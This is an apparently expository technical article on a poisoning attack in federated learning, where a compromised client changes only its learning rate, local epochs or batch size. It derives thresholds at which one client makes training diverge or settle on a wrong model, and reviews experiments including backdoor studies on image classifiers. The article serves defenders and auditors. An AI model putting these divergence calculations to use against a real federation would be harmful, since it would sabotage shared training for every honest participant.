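# Manipulated client hyperparameters in federated learning: effects on convergence, detection and defence

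## What a client controls in federated training

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. A central server sends the clients the current shared model (the global model), each client trains it for a while on its own data, and the server combines the results into a new global model. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reports that by 2019 Google used the method for its Gboard keyboard and Apple for QuickType. The paper calls federations of phones and similar devices "cross-device", and federations of organisations, typically 2 to 100 of them, "cross-silo".

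This arrangement gives the client control over much of the training. An attacker who takes over a client can leave its data and training program unchanged and alter only a few hyperparameters: how far the model moves at each step, how many times the client goes through its data, and how many examples it uses per step. If the change is large enough, the global model may learn slowly, settle at a worse level of performance or fail to learn at all.

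### One round of federated averaging

The standard procedure is federated averaging, or FedAvg. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced it, along with the term federated learning, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. In *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a survey of more than 200 papers, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) note that FedAvg remains the most used aggregation rule, the formula a server uses to combine what clients send.

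A round begins when the server picks some of the clients and sends them the global model, a long list of numbers (the parameters) written $w_t$ for round $t$. Each chosen client $k$ makes a copy $w$ and divides its $n_k$ examples into batches of $B$ examples. For each batch $b$ it then takes one step:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here $\ell(w; b)$ is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are on the batch. The gradient $\nabla \ell$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the client moves $w$ in the opposite direction. The factor $\eta$ scales each step. The client makes $E$ passes through all its batches.

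The client ends with a model $w_k$. The difference $\Delta_k = w_k - w_t$ is its update, and the length of that vector, the update norm, measures how far the client has moved the model. The server adds the weighted average of the updates to the old global model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j} \, \Delta_k$$

where $S_t$ is the set of clients in the round. A client with twice as much data counts twice as much. (In the original version clients upload $w_k$ itself and the server averages the models. Since the weights add up to one, the result is the same.)

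The three settings $\eta$, $E$ and $B$ are hyperparameters, which someone chooses before training, whereas training itself adjusts the parameters. Their names are the local learning rate ($\eta$), the number of local epochs ($E$) and the batch size ($B$). The last two, with the amount of data, fix the number of local steps a client takes in a round:

$$\tau_k = \frac{E \, n_k}{B}$$

A client with 600 images, a batch size of 10 and 5 local epochs takes 300 steps. With 20 epochs it takes 1,200. If it puts all 600 images into one batch and makes a single pass, it takes one step.

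These choices strongly affect training speed even when every client is honest. McMahan and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with 100 clients of 600 images each, ten of them per round. The model needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy with one local step per round, but only 20 with 300 steps. The gap shrank to 483 rounds against 229 when most clients held only two of the ten digits, an extreme case of non-IID data (client datasets that differ in distribution). All clients changed their settings together in these runs, and the experimenters retuned the learning rate each time, so the figures show the effect of an operator's choice, not an attack.

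### Who sets the values and who checks them

The server's operator normally sets the clients' hyperparameters. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Lachnit and Karame, 2025) describes a setup phase in which the server selects them and distributes them to all clients. In Google's production system, presented in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019), the server sends each phone a "plan" that holds the computation and instructions for running it. *Configure Clients*, a documentation page for the widely available software framework Flower, lists batch size, local epochs and learning rate among the values that the server sends. The server can also change these values during training, as in Flower's example of a learning rate that falls over the rounds.

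Other software keeps a setting on the client's side. NVIDIA's *FL server configuration file*, a page for an older framework, shows a client configuration file that contains "local_epochs": 20, so anyone who can edit that file can change the number of local epochs.

Wherever the value is stored, the client applies it, and ordinary FedAvg cannot check that it did. The server's formula uses only $n_k$ and $\Delta_k$ from each client, not $\eta$, $E$ or $B$. The server has to "blindly trust" the local training, as Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) put it in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*. This is partly deliberate. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) explains that the client's data and training process are hidden from the server to protect privacy. Some systems also use secure aggregation, an encryption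 protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates, so the server cannot inspect any single client's $\Delta_k$.

McMahan and colleagues knew that clients might send corrupted updates but put the problem outside the scope of their paper. Deployed systems can add protections that are not part of FedAvg. Google's system, for example, uses Android to confirm that the participating device and app are genuine.

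### The threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker controls, knows and wants. Here the attacker controls the training settings of one or more clients, called manipulated clients. The other clients and the server are honest. On a manipulated client, the attacker changes the local learning rate, the number of local epochs or the batch size, either once or from round to round. The attacker does not change the examples, their labels, the loss function or the training program. The client reports its true number of examples, because a false count would change its weight in the average, which is a different attack. It uploads the program's output unaltered.

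The attacker knows the client's own data, the settings the server broadcasts, and the global model in each round the client joins. It does not see other clients' data or updates, and it need not know the server's aggregation rule. This is limited knowledge by the standards of the field, where several well-known attacks assume that the attacker can read the honest clients' updates before composing its own.

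How much such an attacker can do depends heavily on the kind of federation. Among five hospitals with equal amounts of data, one manipulated client has a fifth of the weight in every round. Among 500 phones in a round, it has a five-hundredth, and the server may never pick the same phone again. Avent and colleagues put the population of a cross-device federation at one million to ten billion devices, of which 50 to 5,000 train in any one round. They conclude that an adversary with a single client may be insignificant in a cross-device federation but could have an enormous impact in a cross-silo one. For phones, the threat is therefore serious mainly when an attacker reaches a large share of the devices at once.

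The aim is to harm the model as a whole. Researchers call this an untargeted attack. A backdoor attack, by contrast, plants a specific error and leaves the rest of the model working. Related work also uses the terms "Byzantine", for clients that may send anything, and "denial of service", which *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) applies to attacks that disrupt convergence as well as attacks on the servers and the network.

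The harm can take three forms: delay, a permanently worse model, and divergence.

Delay means that the global model still reaches the accuracy it would have reached, but later. The measure is rounds to target, the number of rounds needed to reach a stated accuracy or loss, compared between runs with and without the manipulated client. If the count rises from 50 to 80, training takes 1.6 times as long. McMahan and colleagues took the best accuracy achieved so far at each round, so that the curve could never fall, and recorded where it crossed the target. That is reasonable for comparing honest settings, but in a test of an attack it would hide a collapse after the model first reaches the target. It is safer to require the model to hold the target for several rounds.

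A model is permanently worse if its accuracy levels off below that of the undisturbed run, however long training continues. The measure is the gap between the two runs in accuracy or loss once both curves have flattened. "Permanently" means for as long as the manipulated client stays in training. After removing the client, the operator can resume from an earlier copy of the model.

This outcome can look like delay if the run is short or the target is low. The digit experiment shows this without any attacker. The version with one local step reached 99% late, levelled off at 99.22% after 1,200 rounds and had not improved after 6,000, whereas a version with 1,200 local steps had reached 99.44% after 300 rounds. The first version was slow to reach a target of 99%, but it did not reach 99.3% at all in 6,000 rounds. A report of "slowed convergence" therefore means little unless it gives the target,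 the limit on rounds and the final level.

Training diverges when the loss grows from round to round until the model predicts no better than chance or its parameters exceed the range of numbers the computer can represent. The natural measure is the first round in which the loss passes its starting value and keeps rising, or in which a parameter stops being finite. Honest clients can also cause divergence. McMahan and colleagues found that training a text model on Shakespeare could plateau or diverge when every client ran a very large number of local epochs, though similar treatment did not significantly slow the training of their digit network. Divergence is therefore a reason to check the broadcast settings before suspecting a client.

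### How it differs from other poisoning

Attacks that interfere with training are called poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts false examples or changes labels, and the client then trains on them as instructed. In the crudest kind of model poisoning, the attacker ignores the training result and uploads a vector it made up. A client with changed settings runs the unmodified program on genuine data, but with the wrong values, and uploads the real output. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review and benchmark of poisoning, classifies model poisoning by the stage at which it happens and puts altered learning rates and numbers of epochs under "training-time" poisoning.

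The server receives only $\Delta_k$, so it cannot tell whether a client changed its hyperparameters or altered the update directly. An attacker with full control of the upload could send, without training, any vector that a client can produce by training with a changed $\eta$, $E$ or $B$. Changed hyperparameters are therefore a special case of model poisoning, and Avent and colleagues make the same argument about poisoned data.

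If a defence has a proof that limits the harm from arbitrary updates by a given number of clients, the proof also covers manipulated settings, provided that its assumptions hold in the federation. However, an experiment in which a constructed update ruins a model is little evidence of what a wrong learning rate would do, because a client with manipulated settings still follows a gradient of its real data at every step. If the client takes a single local step, a tenfold learning rate makes its update exactly ten times as large, in the same direction. With more steps, the larger learning rate also changes the points at which the client calculates later gradients, so the direction of the update can change too.

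This attack also differs from false labels in the size of the update. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) cites work in which wrong labels did little in federated training, possibly because averaging diluted their effect. Averaging also dilutes a manipulated client's update, but a higher learning rate can enlarge that update and offset some or all of the dilution.

The attack stands out in practice because the attacker needs only write access to a configuration value, with no new code, knowledge of other clients or skill in optimisation. It can also look like an honest mistake. Huang, Sohail and colleagues (2023), in *Keep It Simple*, a study of unreliable clients, point out that a client may have wrong hyperparameters through malice or misconfiguration. The update is the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether the error was deliberate. An operator can act without knowing,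 since the first remedy is to correct the setting or leave the client out. Avent and colleagues expect non-malicious failures to be less damaging than attacks in general but potentially more common.

### The state of the evidence

No published study appears to be devoted wholly to slowing or stopping convergence by changing clients' hyperparameters. The benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues mentions this possibility but covers it only as part of hybrid attacks, which combine it with poisoned data, mostly to plant backdoors. None of the 15 attacks they list consists of changing hyperparameters alone.

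The closest recent work is by Lachnit and Karame, who give honest and malicious clients separate learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of epochs. In the 15 backdoor papers they reviewed, malicious clients trained for 1 to 15 local epochs and honest ones for 1 to 5. Their main result is that well-chosen settings on the honest clients limited backdoors whatever settings the malicious clients used. Against one strong attack, such settings cut the backdoor's post-attack survival by up to 98.6% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. These measurements do not show whether honest settings give similar protection against delay or divergence.

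Backdoor studies are an awkward source of evidence on convergence because an attacker planting a backdoor wants the model to work well otherwise, and so avoids settings that would stall it. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning Backdoor Attack Based on Frequency Domain Injection*, let their attacker change the learning rate and the number of training iterations, but require high accuracy on the main task and keep the local model close to the global one. *DROP* (2025) reports a search over learning rates, batch sizes and epochs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, but plots only the combinations that kept accuracy at 80% or more. The plot therefore omits the combinations that would be useful for studying convergence, though the text mentions that high learning rates together with many epochs hurt accuracy on the main task.

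More direct evidence comes from studies without an attacker. Huang and colleagues gave clients a wrong learning rate in a small federation. Other researchers have studied clients that do unequal amounts of local work, or free-riders, which do little or no training but still upload something and receive the global model. These studies vary settings that an attacker could manipulate, but they mostly use values that might arise by accident or from differences in hardware. An attacker would choose more damaging values, so the results probably understate what a deliberate attack could do.

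## Calculating how far one client can slow or stop training

Few experiments have tested this directly, so we start with a calculation. If the loss is quadratic, the effect of one client's settings has an exact solution that can be checked with a pocket calculator. Neural networks differ from this model in several ways, but it explains why some changed settings do almost nothing while others end training within a few rounds.

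### One parameter and one optimum

Suppose the global model has a single parameter $w$ and every client has the same loss:

$$\ell(w) = \frac{L}{2}(w - w^*)^2$$

The loss is lowest at $w^*$, the optimum. The number $L$ is the curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient grows as $w$ moves away from $w^*$. The gradient is $L(w - w^*)$, so a step at learning rate $\eta$ turns the error $w - w^*$ into

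$$(1 - \eta L)(w - w^*)$$

The product $\eta L$ determines whether training converges and how quickly. When it is 0.1, each step removes 10% of the error. When it is 1, one step reaches the optimum. Between 1 and 2, each step overshoots the optimum but still ends closer to it. Above 2, each step ends further away, so the error grows exponentially. The same limit applies with many parameters. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) states that gradient descent on a quadratic diverges if the curvature in any direction exceeds $2/\eta$.

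After $\tau_k$ local steps at rate $\eta_k$, client $k$ has multiplied its error by $(1 - \eta_k L)^{\tau_k}$. FedAvg averages the clients' models and therefore their errors too. If $p_k$ is the client's weight in the average, each round multiplies the global error by

$$\rho = \sum_k p_k (1 - \eta_k L)^{\tau_k}$$

Training converges if $\rho$ lies between −1 and 1. In this model, the rounds to target is the number of rounds needed to cut the error 1,000-fold, which is $\ln 1000 / (-\ln|\rho|)$, rounded up.

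### Ten clients, one of them manipulated

With ten equally weighted clients, $\eta L = 0.1$ and ten local steps per round, each honest client multiplies its error by $0.9^{10} = 0.349$ per round, so training takes 7 rounds if all ten are honest. If one client's learning rate changes, the other nine contribute $0.9 \times 0.349 = 0.314$ to the factor that multiplies the global error each round, and the tenth adds a tenth of its own factor.

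| $\eta L$ of the manipulated client | Its own factor | Global factor $\rho$ | Rounds to cut the error 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (honest) | 0.349 | 0.349 | 7 |
| 0 (no training) | 1 | 0.414 | 8 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.314 | 6 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 0.414 | 8 |
| 2.1 | 2.59 | 0.573 | 13 |
| 2.2 | 6.19 | 0.933 | 100 |
| 2.21 | 6.73 | 0.987 | 511 |
| 2.3 | 13.8 | 1.69 | never: training diverges |

A moderately higher learning rate helps the global model here, because at any rate between 0.1 and 1.9 the manipulated client ends the round closer to the optimum than the honest clients do. Extra local epochs at the honest rate help for the same reason. The harm begins just below 2, where a small further increase turns a slight delay into divergence. A client with a fixed, wrong learning rate is therefore more likely to barely affect training or to make it diverge than to cause a long delay.

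A client that does too little work can slow training but not stop it. In *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020) analysed a client that returns the global model unchanged. They proved that the global model still converges, on average, to the one the honest clients would have trained alone. In their version of the quadratic model, the factor is likewise the honest clients' part plus the free-rider's weight, here 0.314 + 0.1. When honest clients make slow progress per round, an idle client with weight $p$ multiplies the number of rounds needed by about $1/(1-p)$, which is 11% more rounds when $p$ is 0.1 and 25% more when $p$ is 0.2.

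Real models have many parameters, and the curvature differs from one direction to another. On a quadratic loss, each direction follows the formula with its own value of $L$. The steepest direction determines whether training diverges, while the flattest usually determines how long it takes. Suppose the example also has a direction with a hundredth of the curvature. With honest settings, cutting the error in that direction 1,000-fold takes 691 rounds. If one client raises its learning rate 20-fold, the same reduction takes only about 250 rounds, and the steep direction still converges. At 23 times the honest rate, the steep direction diverges, so training fails despite the faster progress in the flat direction.

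### Why a small weight gives little protection

In the example, training diverges once the manipulated client's $\eta L$ passes about 2.21. For a client with a tenth of the weight, the threshold rises only to about 2.52, because the weight multiplies the client's error once per round, while an excessive learning rate multiplies it at every local step.

If $h$ is the honest clients' factor and $p$ the manipulated client's weight, training diverges when

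$$\eta L > 1 + \left(\frac{1 - (1-p)\,h}{p}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

This formula holds for an even number of steps. For an odd number, the manipulated client ends on the other side of the optimum, so the minus sign before $(1-p)\,h$ becomes a plus. The exponent $1/\tau$ removes most of the effect of a small client weight on the threshold. The next table gives the threshold when honest clients train at $\eta L = 0.1$ and all clients take the same number of steps.

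| Weight of the manipulated client | 1 local step | 10 local steps | 100 local steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (one of five hospitals) | 9.6 | 2.14 | 2.02 |
| 10% | 19.1 | 2.21 | 2.02 |
| 1% | 190 | 2.52 | 2.05 |
| 0.2% (one of 500 phones) | 950 | 2.78 | 2.06 |

Averaging therefore gives substantial protection when clients take one step per round, but very little when they take a hundred. How far the client must raise its learning rate also depends on the rate the honest clients use. With ten steps and a 10% weight, the threshold is 2.21 if the honest clients train at $\eta L = 0.1$, so the client must raise its rate 22-fold. If they train at $\eta L = 1$, the threshold is 2.26, and the client needs only slightly more than double the honest rate.

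These figures assume that the client takes part in every round. If it appears only occasionally, honest rounds can reduce the error again. At $\eta L = 3$ and a weight of 10%, one appearance multiplies the global error by 103. Five honest rounds more than reverse this, so training still converges if the client joins one round in six, but not if it joins one in five. At a weight of 0.2%, one appearance multiplies the error by 2.4, and training loses roughly two rounds of progress. The client's share of a round can also be much larger than its share of the population. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, give the extreme case in which the server picks a single client per round, so a malicious client controls every round for which it is picked.

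The client's error can also grow too large for 32-bit arithmetic. At $\eta L = 3$ the error doubles in size with every step, so an error that starts at 1 exceeds the largest finite 32-bit floating-point number after 128 steps. If the server averages the resulting upload without checking it, the global model becomes unusable, however small the client's weight.

### When clients have different optima

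The analysis so far has assumed that the same model is optimal for every client. With non-IID data, the clients' optimal models differ, so a changed setting can affect where the global model converges as well as how fast.

Give client $k$ its own optimum $e_k$ but keep the curvature $L$ the same for all. After its local steps, the client's distance from $e_k$ is $(1 - \eta_k L)^{\tau_k}$ times what it was, so its update is

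$$\Delta_k = a_k (e_k - w_t), \qquad a_k = 1 - (1 - \eta_k L)^{\tau_k}$$

The quantity $a_k$ is the fraction of the way to its own optimum that the client covers in one round. The global model stops moving when the weighted updates cancel out, which happens at

$$w_\infty = \frac{\sum_k p_k a_k e_k}{\sum_k p_k a_k}$$

The correct answer is $\sum_k p_k e_k$, the average that weights each client by how much data it has. The two are equal if every client has the same $a_k$.

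When the steps are small, the client hardly moves during a round, so each step covers nearly the same distance and $a_k$ is close to $\eta_k \tau_k L$. Client $k$'s share of the total pull on the global model is then

$$v_k = \frac{p_k \eta_k \tau_k}{\sum_j p_j \eta_j \tau_j}$$

A client's pull is thus its weight times its learning rate times its number of local steps. If one of ten equal clients takes ten times as many steps as the others, its share of the total pull rises from 10% to 10/19, or 53%. Ten times the learning rate has the same effect. Suppose the nine honest clients share an optimum and the manipulated client's optimum lies at a distance $D$ from it. The global model then settles $0.53D$ from the honest clients' optimum instead of the correct $0.1D$, and further training does not correct the error.

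Lachnit and Karame reach a matching condition for a single step. When honest and malicious clients have equal and opposite gradients, the global model moves in the direction of the malicious update if the malicious group's weight times its learning rate exceeds the same product for the honest group. A malicious group with 10% of the weight therefore needs a learning rate more than nine times the honest one.

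The 53% figure holds only for small steps, because once a client reaches its own optimum, further steps stop changing its model. When honest clients take ten steps and the manipulated client takes a hundred, the manipulated client's share of the influence under the exact formula is 52% at $\eta L = 0.001$, 42% at 0.01 and 15% at 0.1. Since a model with many parameters has both flat and steep directions, such a client distorts the flat ones most.

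A client with a learning rate above $2/L$ can push the global model away from the client's own optimum. At $\eta L = 2.2$ and ten steps, for example, $a_k$ is −5.2. In the first table, where the clients have identical data, this setting only delayed convergence to round 100. When the clients' data differ and their optima are a distance $D$ apart, the model still settles, but at $-7.7D$, which is far outside the range between the optima, so the final model is badly wrong.

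*On the Outsized Importance of Learning Rates in Local Update Methods* (Charles and Konečný, 2020) gives an example in which this happens without an attacker. Two equally weighted clients have curvatures of 1 and 2 and optima at 1 and 0.5, and each takes two steps per round. The joint optimum is 2/3, but at a learning rate $\gamma$ the global model settles at $(4 - 3\gamma)/(6 - 5\gamma)$. This is 0.673 at a rate of 0.1, close to the joint optimum, and 1.4 at a rate of 1.1, beyond both clients' optima. The second client's own training is unstable at any rate above 1, yet the averaged model converges at rates up to 1.2. Convergence of the global model therefore does not show that every client trained properly.

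In that example, even honest training at a modest learning rate ends slightly off the optimum because the clients' curvatures differ. Pathak and Wainwright (2020), in *FedSplit*, derived the point that training converges to for linear regression. They found that this point generally differs from the true optimum unless clients take only one local step per round or all share an optimum. *An Operator Splitting View of Federated Learning* (2021) found that it depends mainly on the learning rate multiplied by one less than the number of local steps. An operator should therefore compare a suspect run with an honest run at the broadcast settings, rather than with a theoretical optimum that neither would reach.

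### Objective inconsistency

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) showed in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* that this shift also occurs with non-quadratic losses. The server is meant to minimise the overall loss $F = \sum_k p_k F_k$, where $F_k$ is client $k$'s loss. If clients take different numbers of local steps $\tau_k$, FedAvg in effect minimises $\sum_k v_k F_k$ instead, with $v_k$ proportional to $p_k \tau_k$. Wang and colleagues call this mismatch objective inconsistency, and different learning rates across clients also cause it. It persists when the numbers of steps vary at random from round to round, so a client does not cancel its own effect by changing its settings over time.

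Their main theorem limits how far the result can be from a point where the gradient of $F$ is zero:

$$\min_t \|\nabla F(w_t)\|^2 \le 2\left[\chi^2(\beta^2 - 1) + 1\right]\epsilon + 2\chi^2\kappa^2, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_k \frac{(p_k - v_k)^2}{v_k}$$

The term $\epsilon$ shrinks as training continues. $\beta$ and $\kappa$ measure how much the clients' gradients differ, with $\beta = 1$ and $\kappa = 0$ for identical losses. The second term does not shrink, and Wang and colleagues constructed a case in which an error of that order remains. It vanishes only if the clients' losses are alike or each client has the correct share of influence on the global model. A permanently worse model therefore requires both a wrong setting and non-IID data.

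$\chi^2$ is 0.73 both for the client with ten times the steps and for a client with a tenth of the steps, although in the example with optima $D$ apart the first moves the model by $0.43D$ and the second by only $0.09D$. The bound is for the worst possible arrangement of data, so an auditor can use it to rule out large harm but not to rank settings. It also assumes small learning rates and does not cover divergence. The paper's proposed correction, FedNova, divides each client's update by its number of steps.

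Some of this inconsistency exists even when all clients are honest. If they all run the same number of epochs at the same batch size, a client with more data takes more steps and also has a larger weight. Horvath, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) found in *FedShuffle* that, in the quadratic case, each client's influence is proportional to the square of its data size. A client with 100 examples beside one with 900 would have 1.2% of the influence instead of the intended 10%. A manipulated client with a large dataset therefore starts with more influence than its nominal weight.

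### The two effects of batch size

Batch size affects these formulas through the number of local steps. With 640 examples, a client takes 10 steps per epoch at a batch size of 64 and 640 at a batch size of 1. When steps are small, one client of ten that cuts its batch size from 64 to 1 increases its share of the pull from 10% to 88%, because it takes 640 of the 730 steps per epoch. If it instead puts all 640 examples into a single batch, it takes one step per epoch and its share falls to about 1%.

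The other effect is noise. The gradient on a batch is an estimate of the gradient on all the client's data. If the variance of the estimate from one example is $\sigma^2$, a batch of $B$ independently drawn examples has a variance of $\sigma^2/B$. Each step adds fresh noise and shrinks what earlier steps left, so after $\tau$ steps the variance of the client's model is

$$\frac{\eta \sigma^2}{B L (2 - \eta L)}\left[1 - (1 - \eta L)^{2\tau}\right]$$

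Fraboni and colleagues derived the continuous-time version of this expression. With $\eta L = 0.1$, cutting the batch size from 64 to 1 multiplies the variance by 73. Averaging reduces the effect because each client's variance is multiplied by the square of its weight. If the other nine clients keep their batches of 64, the global model fluctuates around the optimum with about eight times the normal variance, and its loss levels off about eight times as far above the minimum. How noticeable this is depends on how small that gap was originally.

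The formula probably overstates the noise in practice, because FedAvg clients usually shuffle their data and go through it without repeats. Horvath and colleagues found this less noisy than independent draws. But while noise on a quadratic loss only scatters the result around the right point, *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging and Federated Richardson-Romberg* (2024) proves that for other losses it also shifts the average result, even when all clients have identical data.

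### Where neural networks depart from the model

The quadratic model's weakest assumption is that the curvature is fixed and independent of the learning rate. When a neural network trains with full batches at a constant learning rate $\eta$, the largest curvature of its loss, or sharpness, typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and then hovers there, so it depends on the learning rate. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the loss fluctuates from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods.

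Khandelwal, Crawshaw and Liu (2026) observed similar behaviour in FedAvg in *How Edge of Stability Hinders SCAFFOLD in Federated Optimization*. They trained small image-recognition networks on 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, split among eight clients. Doubling the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.01 halved the level at which the sharpness settled, but changing the number of local steps made almost no difference. With FedAvg, the sharpness settled at about 550 when the clients had similar data and about 350 when their data differed strongly. On two easier datasets, the sharpness fell before it reached such a level.

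This affects the divergence threshold in two opposite ways. Honest training may itself raise the curvature until there is little room for a higher learning rate, so the real margin could be far smaller than the 22-fold margin in the example. But training can also survive crossing the limit. *Self-Stabilization* (2022) describes how networks stabilise themselves near the edge, where a quadratic loss would grow exponentially. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) describes a "catapult" phase in which a large learning rate first drives the sharpness down. Khandelwal and colleagues gave all clients the same rate, so their results do not show which effect is stronger when only one client's rate is too high. An operator cannot work out a safe learning rate for a real network from the threshold of 2.21. The change does seem to be abrupt in real networks too, since Huang and colleagues found no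 loss of performance up to 40 times the honest rate and a collapse beyond it.

Momentum, a common addition to gradient descent, makes each step partly repeat the previous ones. In its usual form, it raises the limit on $\eta L$ from 2 to $2(1 + m)$, or 3.8 for the typical momentum value $m = 0.9$. It also increases the effect of extra steps. By Wang and colleagues' formula, ten steps with $m = 0.9$ have the pull of 41 plain steps, and a hundred have the pull of 910. If one client of ten takes a hundred steps while the others take ten, it gets 71% of the pull, compared with 53% without momentum. This calculation assumes small steps and momentum that restarts from zero each round.

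Adaptive optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient separately for each parameter. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that the relevant curvature is then the curvature after rescaling. A client's error also no longer shrinks or grows by a constant factor at each step. Adam's steps have roughly the same length however large the gradient is, so too high a learning rate tends to make the error grow linearly with the number of steps rather than exponentially.

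Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a chosen length $C$, so no step of plain gradient descent can be longer than $\eta C$. A client with weight $p$ can therefore move the global model by at most $p\,\eta\,\tau\,C$ in a round, which rules out exponential growth within the round. However, this limit is proportional to the client's learning rate $\eta$ and number of steps $\tau$, both of which the attacker controls.

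## What experiments show about a changed learning rate

Only one published experiment appears to have raised a single client's learning rate and left the rest of the federation unchanged. Huang and colleagues ran it to see how much damage a configuration error would do. Lachnit and Karame made many more measurements with attackers that used their own learning rate, but those attackers were also planting backdoors. In both studies, a high enough learning rate reduced the global model's accuracy to chance.

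### One wrong client among six

Huang and colleagues used pictures from motion-triggered wildlife cameras around Wellington, New Zealand. The 270,450 images come from 187 locations and fall into 17 categories of very unequal size. About a quarter contain no animal. Six clients trained SqueezeNet, a small image-recognition network, with the Adam optimiser, and the server combined their models with FedAvg. Training ran for 100 rounds, with 10 local epochs per round and a batch size of 128. Five clients kept a learning rate of 0.0001, while the experimenters raised the sixth client's rate step by step to 0.01.

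They measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a task with two classes, this is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and a model that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5.

When the sixth client's learning rate was 0.004 or lower, the final AUROC stayed at about 0.88. At higher rates, the AUROC never exceeded 0.5 in any round, so this one client must have done decisive damage from the start. Misplacing the decimal point by one position (a rate ten times too high) did no visible harm here, but misplacing it by two (a hundred times too high) prevented the federation from learning anything.

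The finding of "no visible harm" is limited because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks examples, so it can stay the same while the loss gets worse. Huang and colleagues also compared only final levels and did not report how many rounds training took to reach a target, so a learning rate 20 or 40 times the honest one could still have slowed convergence.

A tenfold rate did do harm when the client's labels were also wrong. In a preliminary test, Huang and colleagues trained 15 clients at the low rate of 0.0001 and mislabelled the data of seven. The AUROC after 20 rounds was 0.86, compared with about 0.90 when all 15 had correct labels and 0.88 when only the eight correctly labelled clients took part. They then ran five normal clients with one mislabelled client. Raising that client's rate from 0.0001 to 0.001 lowered the final AUROC from 0.88 to 0.85 and slowed the early rounds. One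 mislabelled client in six at the tenfold rate thus did about as much harm as seven in 15 at the normal rate, although the two federations are not strictly comparable.

The pull formula for small steps shows why the labels matter. If the six clients have equal amounts of data, a tenfold learning rate raises one client's share of the total pull from 17% to 67%. That client mostly pulls towards a model that also suits the others if its labels are correct, but towards a different model if they are wrong. The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but the argument should roughly hold for Adam, whose steps also lengthen in proportion to the learning rate. This threat model excludes attackers who change labels, but the result still matters to an operator because a client with unusual but genuine data could have a similar effect.

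The 40-fold margin almost certainly does not apply to other federations. It depends on how far the honest learning rate lies below the highest rate that still works, and the honest rate here, 0.0001, is low for Adam, whose usual default is 0.001. If the honest clients had used that default and the limit had stayed at 0.004, the margin would have been fourfold.

The size of the federation also matters. Since Adam's error tends to grow linearly, averaging over many clients may give better protection than the quadratic model implies, but nobody appears to have tested this. The experiment covers only one dataset, one network and one learning rate for the honest clients, and the paper mentions no repeated runs. Still, it shows that one client with genuine data and a wrong learning rate can stop a small federation from learning, which is reason enough to check clients' learning rates.

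### Attackers with a learning rate of their own

Lachnit and Karame simulated 100 clients, ten of them malicious. The server chose ten clients per round, so each round included one malicious client on average, and about a third of rounds included none. The clients trained ResNet20, another small image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, with a different mix of the ten classes on each client. Each client trained for two local epochs per round with a batch size of 64 and a momentum of 0.9.

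The honest learning rate started between 0.05 and 0.5 and shrank by 0.1% per round. The experimenters set the malicious rate to multiples of the honest one, from a fraction to at least ten times. The malicious clients attacked for 200 rounds, starting at round 1,000, when honest training at the default settings had brought accuracy to 86.06%. Training then continued for 4,000 more rounds. Backdoor researchers often start an attack near convergence, but this timing makes it impossible to measure how much the attack would have delayed learning.

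The paper tests four recent backdoor attacks, A3FL, Chameleon, DarkFed and FCBA. With DarkFed, high multiples of the learning rate caused exploding gradients, in which gradients and parameters grew out of control. Accuracy fell to 10%, equivalent to random guessing among ten classes, when honest clients started with learning rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. FCBA behaved similarly, and accuracy also collapsed with two larger networks, MobileNetV2 and VGG17.

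Both attacks involve more than a changed setting. DarkFed's clients have no real task data and train on a substitute dataset, while FCBA's clients enlarge their updates before uploading them. The paper describes no such collapse for A3FL or Chameleon, so the high learning rate may have caused it only in combination with these other manipulations. The tests of other settings are consistent with this. With FCBA, accuracy also fell to 10% when malicious clients used a batch size of 32 and honest ones used 64 or 128. With the other three attacks, changes in batch size moved accuracy by less than one percentage point, and changes in local epochs moved it by less than three.

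A later test in the same paper is more worrying for an operator. Lachnit and Karame let the attackers adapt to the honest clients' settings. A "greedy" attacker chose its learning rate, local epochs, batch size and weight decay (a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at each step) one at a time, taking the value of each that had produced the strongest backdoor in earlier tests. The honest clients used the settings the paper recommends against backdoors: a starting rate of 0.15, ten local epochs and a batch size of 32. The attackers were active for 100 rounds, followed by 1,000 rounds without them. With plain FedAvg, average accuracy on the ordinary task was as follows:

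| Attack | During the attack | In the 1,000 rounds after it |
|---|---|---|
| A3FL | 83.4% | 86.9% |
| Chameleon | 84.4% | 86.8% |
| DarkFed | 11.4% | 10.0% |
| FCBA | 11.8% | 70.1% |

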